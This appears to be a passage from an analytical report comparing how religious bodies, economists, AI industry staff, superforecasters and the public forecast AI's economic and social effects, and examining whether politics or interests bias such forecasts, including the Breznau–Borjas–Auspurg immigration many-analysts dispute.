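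Secular organisations share many of these concerns. *Ensuring Representation and Eliminating Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a resolution from the NAACP, the US civil rights organisation, uses the same "whereas" and "resolved" format as the Southern Baptist text but concentrates on bias and representation. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, objected in its *Open Letter to the White House* to the government's use of untested AI in health care, veterans' benefits and security screening. The Vatican also warns of biased medical AI, and of algorithms that judge people by their past behaviour.

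Religious bodies warn of a few harms that others don't. The Vatican warns of idolatry, in which people turn to AI for the meaning they should seek in God. One of the Fiqh Academy's conditions is that AI must not insult religions or their symbols. None of the eleven resolutions in the Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) is about AI itself, but one holds that digital technology can't replace a congregation that meets in person. Baptists have doctrinal reasons for this view, since they practise baptism and the Lord's Supper as a gathered congregation. Churches also depend on attendance, which gives them a material interest in the same view.

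These texts may reflect outside influences as well as doctrine. The Future of Life Institute, which hosts the evangelical letter and collects signatures for it, is a secular nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The leaders' opposition to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" closely matches the institute's concerns. Technology companies have also had access to the Vatican. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reports that church leaders have held talks with executives from firms including Google and LinkedIn for nearly a decade, and that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical. These contacts don't establish who influenced whom, but they make it hard to treat the religious texts as independent confirmation of what AI safety groups or companies believe.

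### Religious conservatives and progressives

The Southern Baptist Convention and the Episcopal Church disagree about many political and religious questions. At its June 2026 meeting, the Convention adopted resolutions on pastors and immigration (Baptist Standard, *SBC adopts set of hot-button resolutions, elects officers*, 2026). The proposed texts reserved the office of pastor for men, supported lawful deportations and rejected amnesty. The Episcopal Church is much more liberal and has ordained women as priests since the 1970s.

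Their positions on AI are closer. The Southern Baptists had already called on leaders to regulate it carefully, and some Episcopal Church members proposed in *Support Regulations on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that their church support such rules. Christian and Jewish leaders, including evangelicals, also signed a joint statement in Rome saying that AI must stay under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*.

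The agreement extends to a dispute in Congress over state regulation of AI. In *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*, the broadly conservative National Association of Evangelicals explained why it had joined other faith leaders in opposing a ban on such regulation. The ban was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the main tax and spending bill of Trump's second term. In a November 2025 letter hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an AI policy group, faith leaders opposed another attempt to override state rules. The evangelical association was on the same side as the union leaders who objected to Trump's plans, and against a president whom most white evangelical voters had supported.

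Religious conservatives also disagree among themselves. The evangelical leaders told Trump that the United States must win the AI race and that they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly". They didn't mention the power of large AI companies, one of the Vatican's main concerns. Their letter may reflect their politics, and they also had reason to stress goals they shared with the president they hoped to persuade. TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that one of the two lead signers, Samuel Rodriguez, spoke at Trump's 2017 inauguration, and that the other, Johnnie Moore, served on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign. The letter came from a small group. Fox News counted 18 signers soon after its release.

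Some strictly Orthodox Jewish leaders, who are also very conservative, have gone much further in opposing AI. Keene reported in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel summoned more than a dozen colleagues to an urgent meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, and that leaders announced an emergency fast day. The fast is good evidence that the rabbis take the danger seriously, but outsiders can't tell from it what the rabbis expect to happen or when.

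Left-right politics predicted the policies of think tanks and politicians better than their forecasts, but it is a poor predictor even of religious bodies' policies on AI. Religious bodies fit better on a scale with trust in markets to steer technology at one end and insistence on moral limits at the other, which separates many religious conservatives from the free-market right. Evidence of broad agreement among religious bodies is still limited, because joint letters attract people who already agree and don't record who declined to sign. These bodies also make so few forecasts that they could agree about regulation while expecting very different futures.

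### Are these texts risk assessments?

Vagueness alone doesn't disqualify these texts as risk assessments, since Anthropic's "low" rating of its own models has no number either. The Vatican comes closest to a risk assessment when it compares dangers, writing that the existential risk from AI "demands serious attention" but that misuse by people with malicious intentions is the "more immediate and pressing concern". That ordering resembles the answers AI researchers gave O'Donovan and colleagues. The Vatican also explains how some of the harms would come about, such as those from autonomous weapons. It considers loneliness and the loss of meaningful work too, which analysts may leave out because they are hard to measure.

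The Vatican gives little evidence about how likely its warnings about AI are to come true, whereas Anthropic published tests that METR could criticise. The Catholic magazine *Commonweal* points out that much of the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* is an extended reflection on the deeper questions AI raises about human nature and ethics. When the document warns that AI could widen inequality, it quotes Pope Francis on what the evidence suggests about digital technologies but doesn't discuss the evidence itself.

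The moral rules also differ from judgments of risk. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as human soldiers do, an analyst who cared only about the number of deaths would lower the risk rating. The Vatican would still object, because it thinks machines lack the capacity for moral judgment that a decision to kill requires.

The Vatican's passages on weapons, jobs and fake media are best read as partial risk assessments, which identify harms and their causes but leave out most of the analysis of how likely those harms are. The Fiqh Academy's ruling and most of the Southern Baptist resolution are statements of what people ought to do. A panel of forecasters could still base its questions on the harms that religious bodies name and add its own dates and probabilities.

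## Five groups answer the same economic questions

Economists and people at AI companies put numbers on their growth forecasts, which religious bodies seldom do, and the two groups' numbers are far apart. In a collection of published forecasts, Cunningham, the former OpenAI economist, found that most economists expected AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most AI insiders expected 3 to 30. After ten years, an extra point of annual growth makes an economy about 10% larger than it would otherwise have been, and an extra ten points makes it about two and a half times as large.

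When Karger and colleagues put the same questions to economists, AI industry staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, the groups' typical answers were much closer together than the forecasts in the collection. The forecasters in the collection chose their own measures, dates and assumptions, so comparing their forecasts may exaggerate how much a forecaster's profession or employer determines the forecast.

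### What the published forecasts measure

Ten of the 14 studies in Cunningham's main table put AI's effect at 1.5 points a year or less, and Acemoglu's 0.07 is the lowest. Several teams borrowed Acemoglu's formula, so the ten estimates are not independent. Economists at the International Monetary Fund also used almost the same exposure, profitability and cost-saving figures as he did, and forecast 0.2 points a year for Europe. If those figures are too low, both forecasts are too low.

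The estimates in the other four studies range from 2.5 to 30 points. The 2.5 comes from the Bank for International Settlements, whose economists assumed that AI would add 1.5 points to productivity growth and calculated the effect on GDP. They based that assumption on two earlier studies also in the table, including one from Goldman Sachs, so their figure adds little new evidence about AI.

The two largest numbers are not plain forecasts either. Korinek and Suh's 18% is conditional on AI being able to do all human work within 20 years, and it is the economy's total growth, not the extra growth due to AI. The 30% comes from running GATE, a growth model from the research organisation Epoch AI, with its default settings. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, wrote that he did not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

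The studies also measure different things. Goldman Sachs forecast output per worker, Acemoglu forecast total factor productivity (TFP), and Epoch AI modelled world output.

AI insiders often speak more loosely. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Amodei, who said AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop interprets this as growth of 100% a year, but the quote doesn't specify how long each doubling would take, and an economy that doubles every five years grows by about 15% a year.

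### Who took part in the survey

Karger and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026.

| Group | Where the researchers found them | Pay | Final sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Publications on AI, technology or growth; conferences; top-100 departments | $100 an hour | 69 |
| AI industry staff | Leading AI developers and heavily funded start-ups | $100 an hour | 27 |
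| AI policy researchers | US think tanks and similar bodies | $100 an hour | 25 |
| Superforecasters | The researchers' existing contacts | $60 an hour | 38 |
| General public | An online panel | $30–40 in total | 401 |

The survey took eight hours on average. The team contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) completed it and 121 met the criteria for the final sample. The completion rate was about 1.4% in the AI industry and far higher among superforecasters (38 of 54) and the public (401 of 1,395).

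The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those on the invitation list. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented economists, which changed the results little. Weighting can correct for age or location, but not for an opinion that makes people less likely to answer. In a summary for the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger and colleagues called the 69 who took part "leading economists", although only two came from the pool of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates.

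The team offered prizes for the best written reasoning, but not for accuracy. It reported the results by group and quoted respondents anonymously, so a striking forecast would not have brought anyone publicity or investors.

### Three scenarios for AI

Respondents read descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
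- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, writes books of prize-winning quality, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI would be as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios don't cover adoption, and the team told respondents that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay it.

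Respondents gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast growth and other outcomes both without assuming any scenario and assuming each one in turn. For most results, Karger and colleagues combined the industry staff and policy researchers into one group of 52 "AI experts". This makes the survey less useful for judging how working at an AI company affects forecasts, because nearly half of that group works elsewhere.

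| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Annual growth to 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth around 2050 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work in 2050, if progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 55% | 58% |

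All rows except the first show medians. US growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, so the typical respondent in every group expected almost no change by 2030. Yet economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid progress in AI. In their written explanations, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. One economist wrote, "Power plants and robots need to be built first".

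The economists' growth forecast of 2.5% was still more optimistic than most official and commercial forecasts. Of nine other forecasts for the period to 2030, eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%. The ninth was 2.8%, from the White House budget office, which has a political interest in high growth.

### Differences between groups and within them

Karger and colleagues conclude that forecasts vary more within the groups than between them. This is clearly true for growth to 2030, where the group medians are within 0.1 percentage points of each other. The middle half of forecasts ranges from 2.0% to 3.0% among economists and from 2.1% to 3.2% among AI experts.

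The conclusion holds less well for growth around 2050 under rapid progress. The medians for economists and AI experts differ by 1.8 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.5-point range of the middle half of economists' forecasts (3.0% to 4.5%). The AI experts disagree with each other far more, and the middle half of their forecasts runs from 3.1% to 10.0%. Only 47 of them answered, so their median is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 7.0%.

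A person's growth forecast also predicts their forecast for work better than their profession does. Karger and colleagues separated respondents who expected growth of at least 5% a year to 2030 under rapid progress from those who expected less. About a quarter of economists and just over a third of AI experts were in the high-growth group.

| Share of adults working or seeking work in 2050, if progress is rapid | Economists | AI experts |
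|---|---|---|
| Expect growth of 5% or more | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Expect growth below 5% | 58.0% | 57.9% |

Economists who expect fast growth give answers much closer to those of AI experts who also expect it than to those of the typical economist. Only 15 economists and 16 AI experts are in these high-growth groups, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the pattern suggests that people hold two broad views about how much AI will change the economy, each with supporters in both professions.

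### What economists disagree about

The economists' forecasts could differ because they disagree about how fast AI will progress or about what AI will do to the economy. Karger and colleagues separated these two sources of disagreement with a variance decomposition. Variance measures the spread of a set of numbers as their average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The figures below cover only the spread among economists, so they are not evidence about differences between economists and other groups.

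The calculation starts with three growth forecasts from each economist: a middle one, a low one that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high one that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. Each economist gave one set overall and another for the rapid scenario, and the researchers fitted a bell curve to each set.

The researchers then calculated the growth each economist must expect if progress is not rapid. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects growth of 3.5% if it happens and 2.5% overall. The forecast for the other 90% of cases must then be about 2.4%, because 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 2.4 is about 2.5. The researchers removed economists whose answers were inconsistent by this calculation.

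Next, they pooled all the curves. This is equivalent to drawing a scenario at random, then an economist, and then a growth rate from that economist's curve for that scenario. For growth to 2030, these draws have a standard deviation of 1.49 points and a variance of about 2.23, which is the sum of four parts.

*total variance = uncertainty about effects + disagreement about effects + uncertainty about AI + disagreement about AI*

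| Part | Name in the paper | Share of variance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about effects | Within scenario, within forecaster | 78.7% | How unsure each economist is about growth even if the scenario is known |
| Disagreement about effects | Within scenario, between forecasters | 16.1% | How far economists' average forecasts differ for the same scenario |
| Uncertainty about AI | Between scenarios, within forecaster | 4.9% | How much growth depends on a scenario that each economist is unsure about |
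| Disagreement about AI | Between scenarios, between forecasters | 0.3% | How much forecasts differ because economists give the scenarios different probabilities |

Most of the spread therefore comes from economists' own uncertainty, since the typical economist is very unsure about growth however capable AI becomes. Disagreement between economists makes up 16.4% of the variance, and nearly all of that is about AI's effects. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects rises to 39.7% of the variance, while disagreement about its capabilities is still only 0.2%.

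The 0.3% is small partly because economists think rapid progress would change growth so little. The pooled figures imply that it would add about one percentage point. If two economists accept this, but one gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%, their overall forecasts will differ by only 0.13 points. If both thought rapid progress would add 20 points, the same difference in probabilities would put their forecasts 2.6 points apart.

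The method can produce the opposite result. Karger and colleagues give an example with two imaginary forecasters. Both think rapid progress would add roughly four to six points, but one gives it a 40% chance and the other 10%. Disagreement about AI progress then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about its effects accounts for 3.1%.

The decomposition also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics, because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a probability of 17% or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. The median economist expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. Two economists who gave slow progress probabilities of 17% and 60% could agree on both growth figures and still differ by about 0.3 points in their forecasts for the combined scenario. The researchers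 acknowledge the related problem that two people may imagine different levels of AI when they read the same description.

These problems probably don't reverse the result. Disagreement about what would happen in the rapid scenario alone accounts for 5.6% of the variance, almost 20 times as much as disagreement about AI.

### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion based on the published forecasts, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, if Acemoglu and the AI insiders agreed on what AI will be able to do, they would make similar growth forecasts and largely agree on how quickly firms will adopt it and how well it can replace human work.

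Korinek and Suh's model gives this view some support. Its scenarios use the same economic theory and change only the assumption about AI. If AI takes 20 years to master all tasks, growth reaches 18% a year. If it takes five, output doubles every four years. If some tasks always remain too complex for AI, growth does not take off.

Other forecasts in the collection count against it. In GATE, annual economic growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. The surveyed economists expected 3.3% growth even if AI could outperform people at most tasks. Much of this apparent disagreement about economics is probably about adoption, because GATE's 30% refers to tasks that AI actually does, while the survey's scenarios describe what it could do.

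AI Frontiers offers a third view, in which the published forecasts differ over three questions:

- Can AI learn work that has no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers?
- How much will regulation, legal liability and the habits of institutions slow its adoption?
- Can AI automate research, so that growth feeds on itself?

Only the question about adoption is clearly economic. The question about work without a clear measure of success is mainly about AI. The question about automated research is about both, since the answer depends on what AI can do and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

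Cunningham could be right, and so could Karger and colleagues, because they studied different people. The surveyed economists mostly expect modest effects, so their growth forecasts depend little on whether AI progress is rapid. Those who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected growth of 2.6% to 2030, against 2.2% for the rest. Forecasts by people who expect AI to add ten points or more to growth depend heavily on the speed of progress.

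A direct test would be to ask Acemoglu, Amodei and the teams behind the largest forecasts what growth they expect in the rapid scenario. Similar answers would support Cunningham. If Acemoglu said 3% and Amodei 15%, they would disagree about economics as well as AI.

### Why published forecasts are further apart

The surveyed economists' median forecast to 2030 is half a point higher than their forecast for the slow scenario, and their forecast for the rapid scenario is 1.3 points higher than for the slow one. Both differences fall within economists' published range of 0.1 to 1.5 points, although even the slow scenario includes some progress in AI.

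Only the surveyed AI experts gave forecasts that don't match those their colleagues have published. Their median forecast is 1.4 points higher in the rapid-progress scenario than in the slow one for the period to 2030, and 2.7 points higher around 2050. Even the larger figure is below the 3 to 30 points that Cunningham found among AI insiders. This mismatch has at least four possible reasons.

People with striking views may be more likely to publish them, or to have others repeat them. A quarter of the surveyed AI experts expected growth of 10% or more around 2050 if progress is rapid. If no one else had published, readers would have concluded that AI experts expect double-digit growth. The median AI expert actually expected 5.3% under rapid progress and 3.0% overall. This selection could produce much of the gap.

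Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Anthropic calculated median growth of 5.4% from the public's answers about AI's abilities, whereas members of the public whom Karger and colleagues asked directly about growth gave 2.4%, although the polls took place months apart and covered slightly different periods. Anthropic's method could also partly explain why its staff's figure, 17.1%, was so far above that of the surveyed AI experts.

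The survey may have drawn respondents towards moderate answers. It showed graphs of past growth next to the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too much on these graphs. Before giving their probabilities for the scenarios, respondents also saw the average answers of an earlier expert panel, which gave rapid progress a 22% probability.

Afterwards, the team contacted experts and superforecasters whose answers looked inconsistent or unusual and invited them to reconsider. For example, they flagged people who thought faster AI progress would push an outcome in the opposite direction from what more than 85% of participants expected. The revisions were optional and changed the overall results little. The graphs may have had a larger effect, and the researchers could measure it by showing the graphs to a random half of respondents.

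The sample may also have missed people with extreme views. An engineer who expects AI to transform the world within three years may not want to spend eight hours on a survey about 2050. Aschenbrenner or Douglas might also expect AI to go well beyond the rapid scenario, the fastest one offered. When measuring the spread of growth forecasts, Karger and colleagues treated anything above 10% as 10%. This keeps a few very high forecasts from dominating the variance, but those are the ones most at issue in the dispute with Cunningham.

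In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its regular expert panel, which included 126 AI experts. Their median probability for rapid progress was 23%, compared with 15% in the main survey, but their growth forecasts were similar, at 2.5% to 2030 and 6.0% around 2050 if progress is rapid. Recruiting different people therefore changed the growth forecasts little, but the same institute ran both surveys, so any effect of its wording would appear in both.

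Selection and differences in the questions probably explain most of the gap between the forecasts published by AI insiders and those given by insiders in surveys. Both are well documented, while the effects of the graphs and of missing respondents are harder to estimate.

The survey's funder may also have influenced it. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the study and has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. It also published a 2021 report by Tom Davidson on whether AI could raise annual growth to around 30%. Karger and colleagues found that every group's median forecast was far below that, even under rapid progress, so the main result does not support the funder's earlier work. A funder's interests can still affect which questions researchers ask, and researchers with a different funder might have spent less time on a scenario that economists gave a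 14% chance.

### Similar forecasts, different policies

Respondents also said whether the United States should adopt each of six policies. The table shows the share of each group in favour.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
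| "Manhattan Project" for AI: about $120 billion a year of federal spending | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on the electricity that heavy AI users consume | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

Members of the public were about four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, although the two groups' growth forecasts were almost the same and their forecasts of the policy's effects were fairly close. The median economist expected the policy to raise the share of adults in the labour force by one point by 2030 and to leave growth unchanged. The median member of the public expected a two-point rise in that share and 0.1 points of extra growth. Superforecasters were close to the public, expecting a 1.7-point rise and no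 extra growth, but were only half as likely as the public to support the policy.

Values probably explain part of the gap, but economists may also have had factual beliefs that the survey's two outcomes didn't cover. One called a job guarantee "expensive make-work", and others doubted that the government could find useful jobs for people. Someone could expect the policy to get people into work and still reject it as a waste of money. To separate values from such beliefs, the researchers would also have to ask how much useful work the programme would produce for its cost.

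Material interest does not easily explain the answers about AI policy. Federal spending on AI research would benefit the AI industry and an electricity tax would hurt it, yet AI experts were less likely than economists to support the spending and more likely to support the tax. Separate results for the industry staff would test this better.

Respondents also estimated the chance that the United States would adopt each policy, or something similar, by the end of 2026. For the job guarantee, the median estimate was 0.8% among economists and 10% among the public. Wishful thinking may explain the public's higher estimate, but people with little practice in forecasting also tend to overestimate the chance of unlikely events. If wishful thinking is the reason, supporters of the job guarantee among the public should give it a higher probability than opponents do.

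## Whether a researcher's own politics predict the result

A direct test of whether politics affects forecasts would compare each person's political views with their forecast. Comparing economists with AI experts can't show this effect, since both professions include people on the left and on the right. At least two surveys about AI have recorded respondents' political views. The closest test in which everyone had the same data and the same question was about immigration, and the researchers who have analysed it disagree about whether politics made any difference.

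### Two surveys about AI

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI might have subjective experience, meaning it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. Among those who gave probabilities, the median researcher put the chance at 1% when the survey ran in May 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%.

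The team then checked whether age, gender, religiosity, left-right position or use of generative AI predicted respondents' forecasts. Neither left-right position nor religiosity was a significant predictor in either group. The religiosity result is more surprising, since some religious bodies, including the Vatican, teach that a machine can only ever imitate a mind.

Nothing on the list predicted the public's forecasts. Among researchers, the only significant predictor was how often they used generative AI. The table shows the year by which researchers thought AI had a 50% chance of having subjective experience. It leaves out two who had never used generative AI.

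| Use of generative AI | Researchers | Median year | Mean year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried once or twice | 27 | 2088 | 2349 |
| Every few months | 19 | 2055 | 2092 |
| Monthly | 44 | 2050 | 2265 |
| Weekly | 93 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Daily | 92 | 2048 | 2193 |
| More than once a day | 151 | 2043 | 2078 |

The medians fall steadily as use increases, but the means vary irregularly because a few people gave dates far in the future. In the group of 27, a single answer near the year 9100 could produce the mean of 2349. A regression on the raw years could therefore depend heavily on a few people, so the medians are a better guide. But they don't show that using AI changes people's forecasts, because researchers who expect more from AI may also use it more.

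The survey found no significant correlation between researchers' politics and their forecasts about machine feelings, but this may not extend to forecasts about jobs or catastrophic risk. Left-right politics includes many beliefs about markets and governments that bear on how AI will affect employment, but few about whether machines can feel. A forecast about machine feelings also does little to support the case for a tax cut or a stronger union. With about 430 researchers, the survey would usually detect a correlation of 0.14 or more, but it could easily miss a weaker one, and the extreme answers make a miss more likely.

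Politics did predict some of the respondents' values. In both groups, people further to the right were less supportive of protecting the welfare of an AI with subjective experience, and more supportive of protecting the welfare of businesses. Right-wing members of the public were also less likely to want governments to regulate such AI systems now.

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023 about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050. More officials expected AI to reduce the number of local jobs than to increase it (48% against 17%). Democrats and Republicans didn't differ significantly on this or on AI's effect on the US economy. The party differences they describe were on physical health and quality of life, and Republicans were slightly more pessimistic about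 both.

The parties were much further apart on policy. In 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, the figures had risen to 84% and 68%. Republicans were less likely to support regulation even though they expected slightly worse effects on health. The survey predates the disputes of 2025 and 2026 over job losses and state AI laws, so party may matter more to officials' forecasts now.

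### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

A forecaster's politics could also affect a forecast through technical choices, such as the inputs to a productivity formula, that a survey of opinions would miss. The immigration experiment, reported in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), allows a closer look at such choices. Using data from an international survey, every team of social scientists first reproduced a published study that had found no effect of immigration on public support for social programmes, and then designed its own test of the hypothesis that immigration reduces that support. In total, 158 researchers in 71 teams produced numerical results from 1,253 statistical models.

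The teams had little to gain from any particular answer, because everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found. They still disagreed widely. Some submitted separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which brought the total to 89. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these conclusions, supported it in 23, and in the other 12 said the data could not test it.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the data included six measures of policy support, covering areas from health care to housing. Immigration could reduce support for public housing and leave support for pensions unchanged, so two teams using different measures could reach different results and both be correct.

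Breznau and colleagues asked the researchers, before they began, whether immigration laws in their own country should be tougher or more relaxed, and found no significant link between the answers and the results. All the researcher characteristics they measured, including expertise, explained at most 1.2% of the variance in the numerical results.

Borjas and Breznau reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and nine as anti-immigration. Very few researchers wanted tougher laws, so one such member was usually enough for a team to count as anti-immigration, while a pro-immigration team needed a majority of pro-immigration members.

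| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated effect on support for social programmes | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Share of estimates that were strongly negative | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Share of estimates that were strongly positive | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Average rating by other researchers (0 = average) | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

"Strongly" here means that an estimate was statistically significant and in the lowest or highest tenth of all estimates. The averages differ little, but the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for team size, experience and academic discipline. That gap is equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of all the estimates to the 63rd.

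They traced much of this gap to five choices:

- whether to combine attitudes to different programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or by the number arriving
- whether to allow statistically for differences between countries and years
- whether to use every available country
- whether to include the survey from 2016

No single choice mattered much, but the teams combined their choices in 58 different ways. For each combination, Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from all the models that used it. Differences in these averages accounted for 68% of the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams, or 54% with another measure of a team's views.

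These percentages probably overstate how much the design choices mattered. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. If only one team uses a combination, the average for that combination is the team's own result, so it will "explain" that result perfectly even if the five choices did not affect it.

The ratings in the table come from other participants, who judged descriptions of the models without seeing the results or knowing which team had built each model. Moderate teams received the highest ratings. Strong views may have led the other teams to choose weaker designs, but Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that these reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, and that an unconventional model could be closer to the truth.

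Borjas and Breznau also explain why the 2022 analysis missed the link. Its main regression adjusted for researchers' design choices, but they think ideology affects the result through those choices. Suppose a diet lowers blood pressure by helping people lose weight. Comparing only people who lost the same amount of weight would make the diet look useless. This objection to the regression is sound, but Breznau and colleagues had also checked the unadjusted correlations between researchers' views and their results, and those weren't significant either.

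### A link that appears only after adjustment

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers in Borjas and Breznau's paper but argued that the link between ideology and results was a statistical artefact. Their main arguments, quoted in the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, include one about suppression, in which two variables seem unrelated until the analyst adjusts for a third.

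An invented example with eight teams shows how suppression works. The numbers are the teams' estimates of immigration's effect, and a higher number means a more positive effect.

| | Pro-immigration teams | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Sociologists | Three teams, −1 each | One team, −3 |
| Political scientists | One team, 3 | Three teams, 1 each |
| Average of all teams | 0 | 0 |

Overall, the pro-immigration teams in this example have the same average estimate as the others, but within each discipline their estimates are two points higher. Adjusting for discipline reveals this link, which the overall averages hide because sociologists are more often pro-immigration but also tend to get lower estimates.

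Something similar happened in the real data. Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) show that, with teams weighted equally and no adjustments, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is 0.05 and not statistically significant. Adjusting for discipline alone doubles the gap to 0.10, which is significant. The unadjusted link is roughly zero when ideology is measured by each team's average view.

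Suppression can be real, but an analyst who relies on it should have a reason to expect it. According to the passage quoted in the blog post, such patterns are rare and often indicate a badly specified model. Borjas and Breznau explain that they adjust for discipline because different disciplines teach different methods and may attract or form different political views. This doesn't explain why discipline would hide the link rather than exaggerate it.

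Auspurg and Brüderl's other main objection is that the adjustment effectively removed four teams, with 80 estimates between them, that contradicted the ideology hypothesis. Borjas and Breznau had sorted teams into detailed categories by their members' disciplines, and some categories contained only one team. If, for example, only one team consisted of two psychologists and its estimate was unusually high, a model that adjusts for discipline would attribute all of that unusual result to psychology, because there would be no other team of psychologists to compare it with. The team would stay in the dataset but have no influence on the estimated effect of ideology.

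When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so that the four teams counted, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. Nor was it significant when they used the outcome measure and weights from an earlier paper on the same data. Of the 84 models they ran, 81 showed no significant link. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the charge of a coding error was "simply false" and that nothing in the comment required a correction. Another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026), adds that Auspurg and Brüderl may be biased themselves, because they have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile. But people who check other researchers' work may choose studies that already look doubtful,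 which would produce a long run of failures even if the checks were unbiased.

The count of models in Borjas and Breznau's original paper gives the opposite impression. They ran 883 models and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a looser significance threshold of 10% instead of the usual 5%. Many of their models shared the disputed adjustment, and some predicted only extreme results. Neither count amounts to hundreds of independent tests, because each depends on which variations the analysts chose to try.

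In one check, Borjas and Breznau repeated the analysis with a simpler coding that used only the lead author's discipline, and still found a significant gap of 0.07. This supports their result by showing that it doesn't depend entirely on the detailed categories, though Auspurg and Brüderl's alternatives show that it is sensitive to how analysts treat discipline.

### What remains of the finding

The best remaining evidence for a political effect is in the extreme results. In an analysis that did not adjust for discipline, and so avoided suppression effects and lost no teams, pro-immigration teams were 12 percentage points less likely than the others to report a strongly negative estimate. The standard error was four points, so chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large.

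Borjas and Breznau describe their evidence as exploratory. They tried several outcomes, and pro-immigration teams were no more likely than the others to report strongly positive estimates. The difference they did find depends on weights that the critics dispute.

The researchers had also said beforehand whether they believed that immigration reduces support for social programmes. This belief had almost no correlation with their views on immigration policy (−0.08), and it did not predict their results. If their policy views did affect their results, the effect may not have come from what they expected to find, and it would look more like motivated reasoning than like honest Bayesian updating from different priors.

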